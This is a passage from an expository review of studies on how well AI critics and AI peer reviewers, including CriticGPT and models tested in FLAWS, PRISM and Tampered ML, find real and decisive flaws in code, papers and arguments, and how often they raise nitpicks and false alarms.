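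Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The human critics typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the human critics, but it raised far more nitpicks and reported far more problems that didn't exist.

Other contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but added them less often. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer nitpicks and false alarms, though still more than people working without it. In a harder test, critiques from an early version of the model did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct.

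### The price of a longer critique

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and the more likely it was to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that lets a user choose how far to go. It makes the model begin a comment by quoting some of the code, generates four versions and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then generates four continuations of each and again keeps the best two. After four rounds it has produced 28 critiques, and it chooses the one with the highest total:

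total = reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the method picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. The researchers tried settings that produced two to five comments on average. They didn't know which would be best for training ChatGPT, because to find out they would have had to collect a separate set of training data for each setting.

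How readily a critic should flag steps depends on how common real flaws are and how much work it takes to check a report. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and 2 of them are wrong. A thorough critic catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. On average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real flaws and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 sound steps, so only about 27% of its 6.7 flags are real. A more cautious critic catches half of the flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound steps.

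| | Real flaws flagged | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough critic, 2 wrong steps | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| Cautious critic, 2 wrong steps | 1.0 | about 1.0 | about 50% |
| Thorough critic, 20 wrong steps | 18 | 4.0 | 82% |

If each flag takes an hour to check, the thorough critic adds about 4.7 hours of checking and finds 0.8 more flaws, or roughly six hours for each additional flaw. Six hours is little time to spend finding a flaw that could defeat a safety case, but a lot for a mislabelled chart. The last row shows that the same critic's flags are much more likely to be right when the work is bad. A test that fills papers with errors can therefore make a critic look more reliable than it would be on good papers.

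CriticGPT's record outside its usual task gives some idea of how often its objections are substantial in practice. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a person had already rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors agreed that it had found one serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Second raters working without a critique lowered the rating that far for only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT helped people find flaws they would have missed, but about three quarters of the answers it criticised had no flaw that the contractors considered substantial.

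### What newer models find

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, gave AI models a harder version of the planted-error test. They used AI to identify the main claims of machine learning papers and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. They discarded errors that the model that planted them could then find, which left 713 altered papers. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the sampled errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% of those planted by GPT 5 were valid.

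Five models then read the papers and each listed up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance. GPT 5 did best, including the planted error in 39.1% of its lists, compared with 19.8% to 35.2% for the other models. The error was among GPT 5's first three passages only 19.2% of the time, so about half of its successes depended on listing more than three passages. A model got credit for pointing to the right passage, whether or not it identified the error as one that defeated a main claim.

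Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested newer models and also looked for false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations or the general content, and were subtle, clear or blatant. The researchers tested three leading models with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions on what to check. They also tested six other systems or configurations, including their own reviewer, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools for checking calculations and reading cited papers.

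| Reviewer | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
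| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

These rates are much higher than those in *FLAWS*, but the gap doesn't measure progress, because Xi and colleagues removed the easier errors before testing. In both tests, a reviewer's performance depended heavily on the task it received. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when told to review a paper but did better when told to look for errors.

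Detailed instructions can also improve both sides of the trade-off. On machine learning papers without planted errors, they cut GPT-5.5's flags from 131 to 69 and its clearly false flags from 12 to 9. The share of flags that were clearly false still rose from about 9% to 13%, because GPT-5.5 made fewer of the general comments that are rarely wrong. Someone who compared only the percentages would think the instructions had made GPT-5.5 less reliable.

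For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. This measures the share of flags that were false, which can differ greatly from the share of sound steps that were flagged. In the example with 100 steps, the thorough critic flags only 5% of sound steps, but 73% of its flags are false. The figures here can be low because ordinary papers have flaws of their own, and a correct remark about a trivial flaw isn't a false alarm. A reviewer could therefore score very well by raising only nitpicks. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

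The levels "subtle", "clear" and "blatant" also mix how noticeable an error is with how much it matters. Percentages that add up to more than 100% count as blatant even if the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on them, while a reversed sign in a small term counts as subtle even if it ruins a proof. Zubeldia and colleagues say they left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and matters of interpretation because these often have no clear right answer, but many decisive objections to papers are of these kinds.

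Real errors have been harder for AI to find than planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21.1% of 91 author-confirmed errors in published papers, and at most 6.1% of any model's reports matched one of those errors. Some of the other reports may have been correct, and newer models would probably do better. In another experiment the survey describes, researchers broke the reasoning in papers, but the automated reviewers' comments and scores changed no more, statistically, than they did after superficial edits.

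### Real flaws and serious flaws

In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) collected the flaws that human and AI reviewers had reported in 600 papers from three machine learning conferences, rather than planting errors in them. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, checked each flaw against the paper, threw out invalid ones and labelled the rest "critical" (such as methodological errors and faulty proofs) or "minor" (such as typos and formatting).

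| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found about twice as many critical flaws as the human reviews did. Only about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invalid, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer, but both percentages are probably too low because the judge tended not to reject vague complaints. The scoring method also favours reviewers that report many flaws, because their own valid findings become part of the list they are scored against. If one reviewer reports eight valid flaws and another reports four different ones, they score 67% and 33%, even if the paper has fifty flaws.

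The severity labels are less reliable than the counts. Twenty experienced researchers checked the judge's work on 30 papers and agreed with it fairly well about which flaws were valid. They agreed much less about severity, with a score of 0.347 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Loc and colleagues also report that all the severity labels were within one level of each other, which is always true when there are only two levels. "Critical" is also much broader than "decisive", since a methodological error may invalidate one experiment without refuting the main claim.

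Human reviewers found about five percentage points more of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the five AI systems showed no significant difference. This might mean people look harder, or write more, when they think a paper is bad. The difference isn't independent evidence of better judgement, because the conferences based their decisions partly on those same reviews.

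Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, sorted the weaknesses raised in 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 conference papers, and in one review of each paper by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses people raised concerned a paper's concepts, significance or limitations, compared with 37.9% of Gemma's, which were more often about procedures. But Gemma raised about 13 weaknesses per review and people raised about 7, so its reviews contained roughly five conceptual criticisms, compared with roughly three in a human review. Readers may give Gemma's conceptual criticisms less weight because they are a smaller part of a longer list.

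Yang and colleagues then told Gemma to concentrate on the concerns of expert reviewers, such as whether the evidence supports the claims. In a sample of 600 papers, the share of conceptual points rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%. A score for how elaborately Gemma argued its points rose from 1.77 to 2.96, compared with a human average of 1.58. The instruction changed how expert the criticism sounded much more than it changed the subject matter. Conceptual flaws aren't always more serious than procedural ones, though. Accidentally training a model on the test questions is a procedural flaw that may be fatal to a paper.

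A long list of objections doesn't lead to a harsh verdict either. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that twelve AI models wrote reviews averaging between 194 and 516 words, compared with 155 for people. Yet most of the models gave papers higher ratings than people did.

Some researchers have recently tried to separate objections by their effect on the main claim. *PaperCritic* (2026) uses a rubric that counts a missing comparison as a criticism of soundness if it weakens a claim about performance, and excludes points about wording, formatting or the bibliography. This would filter out many nitpicks, but it groups objections that only weaken a claim with decisive ones.

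*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) labels objections as decisive based on how much weight the reviewer gave them, which may differ from how much they deserve. In one example, an AI reviewer complained that all 250 harmful tasks in a test used openly harmful language, so a simple filter could catch them. The paper labels this objection "fatal" and "decisive" because it came first in the list of weaknesses, the scores were low and the reviewer recommended rejection. The objection would be decisive against a claim that the test covers disguised requests, but not against a claim that it measures how models respond to openly harmful ones.

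AI critics, like people, can judge a paper by the wrong standard of success. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Gemini 3.0 had objected to the accuracy achieved in one paper, and a scientist replied that the goal may have been to come close to the accuracy of existing methods with less computation.

### Tests closer to alignment research

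AI companies want models to do alignment research, which includes rejecting experiments that wouldn't show what they are meant to show. For that reason, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *Tampered ML*, although they drew on machine learning papers in general. They wrote 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair followed a published experiment, and the other contained a planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a measure that didn't match the claim. The proposals were typically about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed about 2% of the text.

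A model had to pick the sounder proposal in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. When it scored each proposal separately, which is closer to ordinary reviewing, it gave the sound one a higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers estimated that about 14% of the pairs had no clear, consequential flaw, so a perfect score would not show perfect judgement.

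The models often noticed the planted flaw and still chose the wrong proposal. Ebadian and colleagues call one such pattern "failure to weight decisive flaws", in which the model criticises both proposals but doesn't work out which criticism matters most. In another case, a model called it a red flag that a proposal left certain failures out of its results. When the order of the proposals was reversed, it praised the same omission for isolating the effect under study. Some models also preferred a flawed procedure because the proposal described it in detail.

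Two models did better on the harder pairs after receiving a separate review of each proposal, with the problems sorted by severity. This suggests that sorting objections before reaching a verdict helps, though the reviews may have helped only by pointing out problems the models had missed.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the disputes between alignment researchers. It contains 951 critiques of positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects where nobody can look up the right answer. Experts rated how correct each critique was, how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, and how much of it was "dead weight", or unrelated to criticising the position.

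These ratings can separate a correct objection from an important one. One text praised approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters needn't think strategically. A critic showed that voters sometimes do need to think strategically. Four experts rated the critique's correctness at 0.96 or higher out of 1, but its centrality at 0.5 or lower and its overall value at about 0.3, because the text had given other reasons for approval voting.

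A critique can also address the central step of an argument and be wrong. One argument was meant to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critic objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection an overall rating of 0.05 or less, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and called it "devastating". The experts gave 0.95 or higher to a better critique, which was that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

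Of the models tested, GPT-5 came closest to ranking critiques in the experts' order, with an error score of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. Extra reasoning before answering made little consistent difference, perhaps because developers train reasoning mostly on mathematics and code. Epoch AI now reports models' results on a larger version of the test, with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings.

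*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model agreed with the experts much more after being trained on these ratings, even on critiques rewritten to disguise their style. Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques, many of them written by AI. Such a judge could already save people some of the work of checking bad objections, but they would still have to decide which of the good ones are decisive.
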